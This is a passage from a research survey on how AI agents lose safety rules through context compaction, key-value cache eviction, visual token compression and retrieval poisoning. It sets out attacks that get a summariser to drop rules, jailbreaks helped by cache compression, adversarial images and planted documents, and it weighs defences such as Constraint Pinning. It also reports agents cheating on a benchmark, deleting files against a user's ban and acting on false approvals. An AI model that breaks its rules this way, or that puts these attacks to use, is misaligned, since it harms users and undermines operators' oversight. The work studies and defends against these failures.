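*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results from real user sessions. Across 44 coding sessions containing 269 user constraints, the next summary kept 81% of the constraints. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a product requirement from the code it has written, whereas a ban on touching a certain folder may exist only in the conversation.

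Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, which asks them to rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation. Its prompt contains three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain why they started. An agent that is already cheating may also have little reason to repeat the rule it is breaking in its summary.

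Summarisers drop rules even when told to keep them. In the ProgramBench runs, the summariser was already told to include constraints that should persist. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a prompt written to save rules kept at most 37.6% of them in long chats. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) told several models to keep every safety rule word for word while halving the text of 20 real agent configurations. With the compaction command from Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five.

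That last test was severe because the researchers counted the rules only after cutting off any output over the budget. The material also came from configuration files, which some agents reload from disk, so the 53% is not an estimate of what Claude Code users lose in practice.

Most of these survival figures come from language-model judges. Chen reports that the results held under a majority vote of three judges, and Wang and colleagues found that their judge agreed well with a human annotator. In the real coding sessions, using a judge from another model family raised the estimated losses from 19% to 24.5%. Such disagreements affect estimates of how often rules disappear, but not the counts of forbidden tool calls.

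### Bulk text and orders to the summariser

An attacker can try to cause the same loss deliberately. Chen tested the two methods distinguished at the start: harmless-looking bulk text with no instruction, and a short instruction telling the summariser to leave the rule out. For either method, the attacker only needs the agent to read their text, for example in a document or a tool's output.

Across the seven models, agents broke the rule in an average of 26% of episodes under the bulk attack and 28% under the instruction to the summariser. Both figures are below the 30% that Chen measured after compaction with no attacker, so these averages give no evidence that the attacks made agents break the rule more often.

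ConstraintRot compacted the history in every episode, so bulk text could only compete with the rule for space in the summary. In a deployed agent, bulk text can also fill the context window and cause a compaction that would not otherwise have happened, so these results do not rule out an effect there. For a session that would have ended without compaction, the fair comparison is with the 0% rate for agents that still had the rule in view.

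The same attack can also have opposite effects on different models, which the averages don't show. GLM-5.1's violation rate rose from zero under ordinary compaction to 22% when the text contained an instruction for the summariser to omit the rule, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 19% to zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate was 4% under ordinary compaction, zero with the instruction and 19% with bulk text. A model that summarises well under normal conditions can be vulnerable to an attack, and resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

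These differences rest on few episodes. The percentages are consistent with 27 episodes per model and condition, which would make 22% six episodes and 4% one. On those counts, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p values of about 0.02 for the change in GLM-5.1, 0.05 for Claude and 0.19 for Gemini. The rise for Gemini under bulk text could easily be chance. The episodes also repeat the same nine tasks, which further weakens the evidence for all three models.

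Chen then searched for more effective wordings on three models and five soft tasks. The table gives the violation rates.

| Attacker's text | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk document with no instruction | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Original instruction to the summariser | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Best wording found for each model | 100% | 85% | 65% |

A model that resists one fixed instruction may fail against an attacker who can try several. Wordings that worked on the two weaker models transferred well between them, but succeeded only 10% to 20% of the time on Claude.

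On Claude, bulk text with no instruction did more damage than the original instruction. Perhaps an order to omit a policy drew the summariser's attention to the policy. A detector that removed every instruction from the incoming text would not change the 40%. The three models averaged 55% with the bulk document. Chen's batches on soft tasks with no attacker gave 40% and 50%, so the document may have raised the rate, but the difference is small for samples of this size.

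A content-based detector has a reasonable chance of catching the instruction to the summariser, though it might miss a mildly worded one, as happened in Biswas's tests. The detector has the same limit with the bulk document as with edits aimed at a compressor, because the harm depends on the budget and the rest of the context.

### Marking text as untrusted

Chen also tried a prompt based on spotlighting, the method of marking outside text that Google's researchers had tested against gibberish. Under ordinary compaction, agents with this prompt broke the rule in 43% of episodes, compared with 40% for agents with no defence. Under the instruction to the summariser, the rates were 45% and 42%. Differences this small mean little, but the prompt clearly did not help.

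Ordinary compaction involves no hostile text to label. The agent breaks the rule because the summary left it out, and labels on other passages cannot restore it. When an attacker does address the summariser, a label would have to influence the summariser before it writes the summary, not when the agent later reads it. Chen therefore recommends treating the summariser, like the agent, as a component that outsiders may try to manipulate.

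### Constraint Pinning

Chen's defence, Constraint Pinning, preserves the agent's rules instead of screening incoming text, and it does not require retraining the model. The software that runs the agent copies each rule into a separate store that compaction does not alter. After every compaction, the software reinserts the rules word for word and checks that the new context still implies them.

With pinning, violations fell to 0% on all seven models, under both ordinary compaction and the two original attacks. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, under 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. Chen gave three models permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing an internal address or buying something below the spending limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their ordinary context.

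With pinning, agents never broke the relevant rule when Chen placed it among 15 others. After the software summarised a tool's output containing a false notice that the policy no longer applied, agents broke the rule in only 2% of episodes. They broke the pinned rule more often, in 17% of 60 episodes, when a message in the recent, unsummarised part of the context was disguised as an update from the operator. With an added statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rule, the rate was 10%, but the difference of about four episodes could be due to chance.

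This weakness arises because the pinned rule and the false update both reach the model in the single stream of tokens described at the start, so the model has to guess which one carries the operator's authority. Better summaries would not solve this. Chen concludes that genuine updates need a channel that outsiders cannot write to.

### Finding the rules to pin

Pinning requires the software to identify which sentences are rules. An operator can list the company's policies in advance, but Yue's instruction was one clause in a chat message. Wang and colleagues built an extractor for such cases. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, copies any lasting rule into a list and ignores one-off requests. The software adds the list after each summary.

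The extractor saved 90.3% to 95.1% of the rules, depending on the type of session. Models given the list chose the compliant option in 93.4% to 96.3% of test questions, while models given only the summary did so in about 54%. Each question had two options, so 54% is close to guessing. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 12.93 seconds.

The extractor did worst on rules about which actions the agent may take, such as sending or deleting, and saved 88.2% of them on average. But it takes rules only from the user's messages, so text planted in a supplier's document cannot simply add one to the list.

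A safety rule can be phrased as a statement of fact. For example, an agent that loses the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin" may recommend a dangerous drug. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules in several grammatical forms and asked GPT-5.4-mini to identify them. The model recognised all the rules phrased as commands, conditions or passive sentences, but only 62% of those phrased as plain statements. When the researchers instead asked whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe, the model recognised 90% of the plain statements but missed a few rules in the easier forms.

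Their system is designed to keep every sentence it has labelled as a safety rule, and it then checks the output. It kept all such rules when halving the text and 80% when cutting it to a tenth. These results depend on the classifier's labels, which determine both what the system preserves and what the score counts. If the rules and procedures do not fit the budget, the system marks the result as unsafe instead of silently dropping some of them. When the researchers removed this check on the most crowded configurations, the system appeared to keep everything but had lost an average of 57% of the rules it should have kept.

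### Permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also contain a permission that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked summaries written by small open models against a record of which actions the user had approved. A summary counted as wrong only if two AI readers agreed that it was. In fresh tests, false approvals appeared in 0.1% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b. The true rates may be higher, because the readers checked only summaries that a simple filter had flagged.

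In one case, Ben Mehta had approved a change and then withdrawn his approval, but the summary said that he had approved it with a condition. The next instance of the agent made the change in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Across two sets of reruns, replacing such sentences cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Chu had not planned the combined analysis.

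False approvals are rare compared with lost rules, but they limit how well pinning works. When Chu planted a false approval and added the correct permissions after the summary, the correction only partly overrode the false approval. A pinned ban may likewise fail to fully override a false statement in the agent's own notes that the ban was lifted.

### What agent frameworks preserve

Chen reproduced the loss with components that developers already use, in 20 runs each. In LangGraph, adding a summarising step raised DeepSeek-V4's violation rate from 0% to 65%. With LangMem, the rate was 95%. In Microsoft's AutoGen, a component that keeps only the most recent messages dropped the rule and led to violations in every run. Microsoft's newer Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction, but this does not protect a rule stated in the conversation.

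After compaction, OpenClaw reinserts parts of the file AGENTS.md, and a setting announced in *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets operators choose which parts. In an April 2026 version of the source code (OpenClaw, 2026), the default sections are "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", and a constant limits the reinserted text to 1,800 characters. A ban in the "Red Lines" section would be reinserted after each summary if it fits within that limit, but a ban typed into the chat would be reinserted only if somebody had copied it there.

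OpenClaw can also prompt the agent to save lasting notes to disk shortly before compaction. According to VelvetShark, the default settings trigger this when the history comes within 24,000 tokens of the context limit, which is at 176,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. A single tool output of more than 24,000 tokens can take the history from below that point to over the limit, and OpenClaw then compacts at once without saving anything. This could happen by accident with a long build log, or an attacker could cause it with bulk text. VelvetShark recommends doubling the 20,000-token reserve that makes up most of this margin.

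Even when the prompt to save notes runs in time, the agent decides what to write down. Yue's agent saved the rule only after the deletions, when it apologised and wrote in its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting.

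## Tokens removed inside the model

A rule that survives search, compression and summarising reaches the model as text, but the model can still lose it. To save memory, many systems discard some of what the model has computed from its prompt. They do this after every text check has finished, and a log of the prompt would still show the rule in full.

### The key-value cache

Each layer of a language model turns every token into three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To write the next token, the layer compares the latest token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token so far and calculates a weight:

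wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. Some detectors of injected text measure these attention weights.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and in long sessions it can become the main use of memory. An eviction rule keeps the cache within a memory limit by deleting the entries of some tokens.

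When a token's entry disappears, the remaining attention weights grow so that they still add up to 1, and nothing in the calculation shows that the token is missing. The model can no longer attend to that token, though the entries of later tokens may carry some of its meaning because the model computed them while it was still there.

### How eviction rules choose

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) compares five eviction rules. Each uses a different method to estimate which entries the model will need, so the choice of rule affects which instructions in a prompt lose the most entries.

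| Rule | Entries it keeps | Instructions it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four tokens and the most recent ones | Later ones |
| H2O | Tokens that received the most attention from later tokens, on average | Later ones |
| SnapKV | The last few tokens and those they attend to most | Later ones |
| TOVA | Tokens that the last token attends to most | Possibly those worded as commands |
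| K-Norm | Tokens with the shortest key vectors | Earlier ones |

Suppose the office assistant's system prompt has 100 tokens, of which the first 60 ban outside email and the other 40 describe the style of its replies. If the cache has room for 50 entries, StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 and the last 46. That preserves all 40 entries for the style instructions but only 10 of the 60 for the ban. The assistant would probably keep writing in the right style, which would make the loss of the ban harder to notice.

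### Uneven losses in system prompts

Chen and colleagues tested the rules on two open models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as which language to reply in. Under StreamingLLM, some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others as the cache shrank. For example, Llama3 almost always replied in the right language at first, but its accuracy fell quickly. Performance also dropped earlier on prompts with several instructions than on prompts with one, which suggests that the difficulty of an instruction is not the only cause.

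To measure a loss that matters for security, the researchers gave each system prompt two parts, a rule that the model must never reveal its instructions and a task. A simulated user then asked the model to repeat everything it had been told. They measured leakage by how much of the task's wording appeared, in order, in the reply.

When the secrecy rule came first, the models still performed the task well with most of the cache gone, but they soon began to reveal the prompt. At very high compression, leakage fell again because the models had lost the text they would have leaked. When the rule came last, task performance declined quickly instead, though the pattern did not reverse exactly.

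The share of entries kept from each part explains much of this. StreamingLLM and SnapKV, the methods that leaked most, also evicted the secrecy rule most unevenly. But K-Norm kept almost equal shares of the two parts and still did badly, apparently because it kept the wrong tokens within each part.

All of this is ordinary loss from compression. The software compressed only the system prompt, before the user's request could influence which entries it kept. The user took advantage of a rule's absence but did nothing to cause it.

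### A separate share for each instruction

The researchers' fairer version of eviction gives each instruction a share of the budget in proportion to its length. For an instruction of n_X tokens in a prompt of n tokens, with room for b entries, the share is:

b_X = b × n_X / n

The software then applies the original eviction rule within each instruction separately. In the example, the fair version of StreamingLLM would keep 31 of the ban's 60 entries and 19 of the style instruction's 40. The split is not exactly even because this version still keeps the first four tokens of the prompt.

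Another remedy is to mark words that the cache must keep. Chen and colleagues protected the central phrase of the secrecy rule without changing the total budget. They scored both remedies by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average gain when the cache lost 40% to 70% of its entries.

| Eviction rule | Protected words, Llama3 | Protected words, Qwen2.5 | Fair shares, Llama3 | Fair shares, Qwen2.5 |
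|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

A gain of 0.22 is large, since leakage would have to fall by 0.44 to produce it if task accuracy stayed the same. Most of the other gains from fair shares are small, and some are within the margin of error. Protecting chosen words helped Qwen2.5 more, but this method requires someone to choose them.

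Fair shares also require the software to identify where each instruction begins and ends. This is feasible for an operator's system prompt but harder for a rule in the middle of a conversation. Equal treatment may also be the wrong aim, because a ban on outside email matters more than a style preference. The experiments covered only fixed prompts compressed in advance, so they do not measure losses from a cache that evicts entries as a conversation continues.

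### Jailbreaks with a smaller cache

Eviction can also make a model refuse less often. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdvPrompter, a method that trains a language model to write fluent jailbreaks. They compared a full cache with FastKV, which passed only a quarter of the prompt's tokens to the model's later layers. With FastKV, the attack's success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for jailbreaks developed on the same model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for those developed on another model, Mistral-NeMo.

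They argue that the wording around a harmful request attracts attention, so FastKV drops the request itself and the later layers have too little evidence to refuse. But a model that has lost the request should also have trouble fulfilling it. RobustKV, an earlier defence, relies on this and evicts the tokens with the least attention in order to remove the harmful request. Ni and Lao counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase, so a confused or harmless reply also counted. The increase shows that refusals became rarer, but harmful help may have risen much less.

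Their remedy, AnchorKV, changes the score that decides which tokens stay:

new score = attention score − λ × average attention score × harm score

The harm score is high if a token's key resembles the keys of harmful requests rather than harmless ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The budget stays the same, so another token replaces each harmful-looking one that is removed. The penalty does not apply to the first four tokens or, by default, to the 30% with the highest attention scores.

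With λ at 10, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 68% to 13%. The average score on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, fell only from 47.6 to 46.6. The full cache scored 49.2. A stronger penalty, with λ at 300, raised the jailbreak success rate to 78%, probably because it removed too much of the prompt.

These figures come from a single random seed, and there are reasons to doubt the explanation. If removing a harmful request prevents refusals, a penalty that removes harmful-looking tokens should make refusals even rarer. The default settings also cannot explain the improvement in the first experiment. If only 25% of tokens can stay and the top 30% are exempt from the penalty, exempt tokens fill every place and the penalty changes nothing.

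Nobody had designed the jailbreaks to influence FastKV, so the experiment is evidence that ordinary compression loss can help an existing attack, at least with this compressor. Ni and Lao also cite earlier work in which SnapKV barely changed the success rate of jailbreaks.

Compressing a model's key-value cache can weaken refusals even if no tokens are dropped. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that storing keys and values less precisely caused some models to suddenly lose safety training. The change did not show up in perplexity, so an operator who uses perplexity to check compression could miss it.

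### Can an outsider choose what the cache drops?

Most published attacks on the cache alter or read its contents rather than making it evict a rule. The overview in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) covers attackers who plant entries, overwrite parts of the cache, flip individual bits or infer other users' prompts from response times. *HijackKV* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the reuse of cached entries to control a reply even when the user's own input contains nothing malicious.

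In principle, an attacker seems able to steer which tokens are evicted. SnapKV uses the last few tokens of the prompt to choose what to keep, and those could come from a supplier's document if it is placed at the end. If the document and the operator's rules share a cache budget, wording in the document that attracts the model's attention could displace a rule, as edits to a document can in a prompt compressor. Compressing the system prompt before any outside text arrives prevents this. For text caches, though, the evidence so far is of ordinary loss, and deliberate eviction remains untested.

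### Changing which parts of a picture survive

There is evidence of both kinds of loss with images. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and turns each into a vector called an image token, which it processes together with the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in several of these studies, uses 576 image tokens per picture. To save computation, a compressor ranks the tokens, often by how much attention they receive from the question, and keeps only the highest-ranked.

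*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) showed that small changes to a picture can disrupt this ranking. The attack alters only regions that the compressor ranks as unimportant, so that these regions displace the ones needed for the answer. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on questions about which objects appear in a picture.

| Picture | All image tokens | 20% of image tokens |
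|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 88.4% |
| With random noise | 95.5% | 79.1% |
| With the attack | 92.0% | 36.3% |

Compression causes a loss of about 9 percentage points on the original pictures, which is the ordinary loss, and 56 points on the attacked pictures. Across all the models, tasks and compressors tested, the extra relative loss under compression averaged 47.6 percentage points for the attack and 2.4 for random noise.

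In a separate test, the researchers added noise to pictures but made the compressor use the token rankings from the original pictures. This restored most of the lost accuracy. The noise had done more damage by changing which tokens the compressor kept than by corrupting the tokens' content.

The main attack required full access to the model and changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which a person might notice. A version for unfamiliar models added a strongly altered border covering about 30% of the patches. This version was weaker, with an average gap of 30 points. The border would be easy to see, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it could pass for a natural margin.

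In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes, of at most 4 brightness levels, and needed access only to the part of the model that encodes images. They ran every attacked picture with and without compression. To exclude errors that compression causes without an attack, they considered only questions that the model had answered correctly both ways on the original picture. On average, 20.4% of the attacked pictures led to a wrong answer only after compression, while 6.9% led to one even with all the tokens. The share that led to a wrong answer only after compression rose from 12% with 192 tokens to 29% with 32.

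Another experiment tested directly whether the token selection was to blame, using failures caused by a different attack. Replacing 7.5% of the retained tokens with better ones corrected 42.0% of the answers, compared with 17.4% for random replacements. Choosing the better tokens required knowing the right answer, so this method can diagnose the problem but is not a defence.

An operator who tests the full model and then deploys a compressed one could miss most of these failures. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* uses a different attack and similarly concludes that assessments that ignore compression can be too optimistic.

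Removing image tokens can also make a model safer. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed the image tokens least connected to the text. This raised Qwen-2.5-VL's average refusal rate across three collections of jailbreaks from 20.4% to 33.7%. Removing the most connected tokens instead severely weakened the model's safety. FastV, an ordinary compressor, cut the refusal rate from 19.0% to zero on one collection and raised it from 8.5% to 29.8% on another.

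### Detecting the altered pictures

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack designed to leave few traces. The attack reduces the attention that the most important image tokens receive, while keeping their content close to the original. It changes the pixels by at most 2 brightness levels.

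LLaVA kept 96.3% of its accuracy on the altered pictures when it used all the tokens. Some questions it answered correctly both in that condition and on the original picture, with and without token compression. It got 22.1% of these wrong when the altered picture's tokens were compressed. Much of this may be fragility rather than successful steering, because a version of the attack that only preserved the tokens' content, without trying to lower their attention, still caused 14.5% to go wrong.

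Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on this attack and three others. Feature Squeezing checks whether simple changes to the picture alter the answer. Mahalanobis-Max measures how far the picture's internal features lie from those of normal pictures. ML-ATD looks at activity in the image encoder, the language model and the component that connects them, and compares it with activity recorded during known attacks. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that each detector caught at a false alarm rate of 5%.

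| Attack | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis-Max | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-Aware Token Attack | 2.4% | 13.4% | 49.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 2.7% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
| CAGE, which damages the tokens likely to survive | 14.7% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Lowering attention only | 6.4% | 27.8% | 80.1% |

ML-ATD was clearly the best of the three, but it missed half of the new attack's pictures. Feature Squeezing flagged a smaller share of the new attack's pictures than of harmless ones.

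Even the 49.7% may be optimistic. ML-ATD was built from examples of a closely related attack, the one that only lowers attention. The figure also averages separate scores for the three parts of the model, with thresholds set on the test pictures themselves. However, some of the harmless pictures had random noise, so ML-ATD was not simply reacting to any change in the pixels.

Making token selection more stable worked better than these detectors, though in a different test. Li and colleagues ranked the image tokens in four copies of each picture, three of them shifted by a few pixels, and kept the tokens that ranked highest on average. With one compressor, VisionZip, failures that occurred only after compression fell from 18.2% to 3.4%. When they optimised the attack against all four copies, failures rose to 12.7%, compared with 17.0% for the same attack without the defence.

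## Documents that push others out of search results

An assistant that retrieves documents passes only the k best matches to the model. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can fill some of those places and keep the passage that answers a question from reaching the model. The added documents only have to match the question better than that passage does, and they need not contain a command or even a false statement.

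### One place for each planted document

Suppose the office assistant passes on five passages, and the contract's late-delivery clause ranks third for the employee's question. Each planted document that scores higher than the clause moves it down one place:

new rank = old rank + number of planted documents that score higher

The clause reaches the model if it still ranks in the top k. Here k is 5, so the clause still reaches the model after two planted documents move it to fifth place, but not after a third moves it to sixth. Each planted document in the top five pushes out the lowest-ranked original passage still there. The damage therefore depends on where the needed passage originally ranked and whether another passage repeats its content. A content-based detector cannot determine either by reading one of the planted documents.

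If k were 10, the clause would stay in the prompt despite the same three documents. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that k affects whether planted documents dominate the clean evidence or only compete with it. But a longer list takes more computation to process, and the attacker can respond by adding more documents.

### Missing evidence and overridden evidence

A planted document can push evidence out of the search results, which causes starvation. Its text can also cause contamination, even if the evidence stays in the prompt. Better training might help a model resist contamination, but it can't supply a passage that the search left out.

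*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (April 2026) tested an attack meant to cause "soft failures", which are fluent replies that discuss the topic without committing to an answer. The attack documents suggested, for example, that sources conflict or that the answer depends on missing details. Across three question sets and three small open models, 80% to 98% of replies became soft failures. The study made room for a sixth document to isolate contamination, so the original passages were still in the prompt and starvation can't explain the result.

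The test favored the attack because GPT-4.1 mini graded the replies, and its grades had also guided the search for effective documents. A separate check by human readers supported the grading. The main results come from old models, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, which may be easier to disrupt than current ones.

When the number of retrieved documents (k) increased from four to ten, the soft failure rate rose from 96.7% to 98.9% on the smaller Llama-2 model and from 85.6% to 92.2% on Mistral-7B. Retrieving more documents can prevent starvation, but here the extra clean passages did not outweigh the planted one. The study has no matching test of starvation alone, in which a passage is deleted and not replaced.

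Blocker documents are an earlier example of contamination. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added one document per question, consisting of the question followed by 50 machine-chosen tokens. The search returned it more than 97% of the time. Depending on the setup, six small open models then failed to answer 28% to 73% of the questions they had answered before. The models still received only five documents, so the blocker displaced one, but after further tests the researchers attributed the refusals to the blocker's content rather than the lost document.

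A perplexity filter could easily spot these blockers, because their mean perplexity was 290.64, compared with 15.93 for clean text. Shafran and colleagues also tried blockers written by GPT-4, which read normally but were less effective in almost every setting, so an attacker at that time had to give up some effectiveness to get fluent text.

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, perplexity separated planted documents from clean passages with an AUROC of 0.548 on general questions, barely better than chance, and 0.760 on questions that require combining facts. On financial questions the AUROC was 0.197 because the planted documents generally had lower perplexity than the clean passages, so a filter that flags high-perplexity text would tend to flag the clean passages first.

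### How much evidence disappears

Most attack studies report the model's final answer, which mixes the two effects. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead counted the relevant documents left in the search results, without having a language model answer the questions. They used 300 questions about scientific claims (SciFact) and 323 about nutrition and medicine (NFCorpus), each with a list of relevant documents. For each question, they planted up to five documents that contained its full wording.

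The table shows the share of questions for which the search returned at least one relevant document in the top ten. The search combined keywords with a simple measure of meaning.

| Planted documents per question | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 55.1% |

Five planted documents pushed all the evidence out of the search results for about 12% of SciFact questions and 7% of NFCorpus questions. In total, 45.3% of SciFact questions ended up without evidence, but 33.7% had none before the attack. Contamination was much more common, with at least one planted document reaching the top ten for every SciFact question and 91% of NFCorpus questions.

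A shorter list would have made starvation far worse. Five planted documents can't push evidence out of a top ten if it already ranked in the first five, but they can fill a top five. With BM25, a standard keyword search, 74% of SciFact questions still had evidence in the top ten after the attack. On a ranking measure called nDCG, a lone relevant document scores 1 in first place and 0.36 in sixth. These questions averaged about 0.34 (0.255 / 0.740), so the evidence typically sat around sixth place. An assistant that retrieved only five documents would probably have lost most of it.

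The planted documents in these tests also contained a command, but the attack worked without it. On SciFact, documents containing only the question lowered the ranking score by almost the same amount as those with the command, and on NFCorpus they lowered it more. With a modern embedding search, these question-only documents reached the top ten every time on both datasets. A detector trained to find commands would find none in a document that only repeats a question.

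The attacker also does not need the exact question. On 162 long SciFact questions, planted documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its informative words, reached the top ten in 39.5% of cases. Documents containing four words, about two fifths, reached the top ten in 89.5%.

When Sung and colleagues attacked all the SciFact questions at once, the planted documents made up 22% of the collection, and evidence remained in the search results for only 41.0% of questions. Documents aimed at one question also appeared in the results for others. An operator who counts only the documents aimed at a particular question would therefore undercount the places in its results lost to planted documents.

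One simple remedy is to reject documents that repeat too much of the question. Rejecting those containing at least 95% of its words, weighted by rarity, removed every planted copy. But this rule is closely tailored to that attack, and stricter versions can sharply reduce the quality of ordinary search. Reordering the results to make them more varied did not change exposure to planted documents.

Ordinary documents can also crowd out evidence. In *Financial Evidence Crowding*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied questions about company finances, where a passage may concern the right company and measure but the wrong year. They compared two sets of 30 distracting passages that were equally similar to the question. In one set, every passage conflicted with a detail of the question, such as its period or business segment. Supporting evidence reached the top ten results 73.6% of the time with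 the conflicting passages and 88.3% with the others.

They also devised a test for displacement in an ordinary index with no added documents. It applies when the evidence ranks between 11th and 100th. If deleting the conflicting passages above it brings the evidence into the top ten, without any rescoring, the failure counts as crowding. Crowding explained 43.5% of these failures. The test requires someone to know which passages support the answer, so it suits audits better than live monitoring. Because evidence often goes missing without an attack, its absence is weak proof of one.

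Few studies count lost evidence like this. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), groups attacks by whether they damage accuracy, privacy or fairness, which puts starvation and contamination in the same category. The limit of k places should also matter when an agent retrieves a few stored memories or tool descriptions. If the ban on outside email were one such memory, planted memories could push it out. But the experiments here all used document or product search, and their rates may not apply to memories or tool descriptions.

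### Attacks that fail during the search

Planted text can also hurt the document that carries it. Many experiments put the attacker's document straight into the prompt, so they don't test whether the search would have returned it. Yin, Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on a complete product search in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (May 2026). The search returned ten products, a language model reordered them, and a second step recommended three of the top five. The attacker edited the description of a product that had ranked tenth after the reordering.

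On average, 79.9% of the edited products were still among the ten search results, so about a fifth of the attacks failed at the search step. The table averages the results for keyword and embedding search.

| Attack | Still in the top ten | Recommended at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order to override instructions | 59% | 15% |
| CORE-Reason, persuasive reasoning | 95% | 54% |
| CORE-Review, imitation reviews | 92% | 47% |
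| TAP, persuasive injections | 88% | 40% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 71–77% | at most 2% |

The fixed order was the strongest attack during reordering when the researchers skipped the search, but it diluted the product's description and made it a poorer match for the query. CORE-Reason did better with the search than without it because its text repeats the shopper's query several times, which raises its search ranking. The successful attacks thus shared the main feature of the documents planted by Sung and colleagues.

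CORE-Reason moved the tenth-ranked product into the top five in 62.5% of cases with keyword search and 72.5% with embedding search. Each time, a competitor lost its place in the top five, and a shopper who never sees a product has no reason to ask about it. Yin and colleagues did not measure how good the displaced products were.

The injection detector Prompt-Guard-2 detected most of the override orders but almost none of the CORE or TAP texts. After further training on examples from 104 queries, it caught nearly all seven attacks. But when one product in ten was an attack, about 29% of the products it flagged were harmless. It had learned the style of these attacks, which a document that only repeats a plausible question may not share.

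All these results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, and one product collection. The attacked products were already competitive before the edit, so the one-in-five failure rate does not apply to new documents written to match a question.

### Counting how often a document appears

An attacker can try to create a hub, a single document that search returns for many different questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which one hub became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

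An operator can easily expose such a document by running many test queries and counting how many of them return it. For example, 1,000 queries that return five documents each give 5,000 places. In a collection of 10,000 documents, each document appears in 0.5 result lists on average, so a hub that appears in 200 stands out.

Suppose another attacker cares about only one question, which happens to be among the test queries. This attacker plants five documents that each appear in the search results for that question and no other.

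| | One hub | Five quiet documents |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in which each document appears | 200 | 1 |
| Places taken in total | 200 of 5,000 | 5 of 5,000 |
| Original documents left in an affected list | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The hub takes forty times as many places as the five quiet documents, but it leaves most of every list intact, while they displace every other result in theirs. To flag the quiet documents by count alone, the operator would have to flag every document that appears in any list, including every document that answers a test query. If the attacker's question were not among the test queries, the five documents would have a count of zero.

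The tool that Habler and colleagues released in February 2026 counts how often each document appears in search results, giving extra weight to high positions. It also checks whether a document appears for unrelated topics and keeps appearing when the queries change slightly. The researchers measured success within an alert budget, the share of the collection that a person has time to review.

In each of two collections of about 5,000 images with 10 planted hubs, the tool found nine of the hubs on a review budget of 0.2%, or 10 items. With a budget of 0.4%, or 20 items, it found all 10, and the other 10 items were harmless. In a collection of financial texts with five planted hubs, the hubs took the first five places on the alert list.

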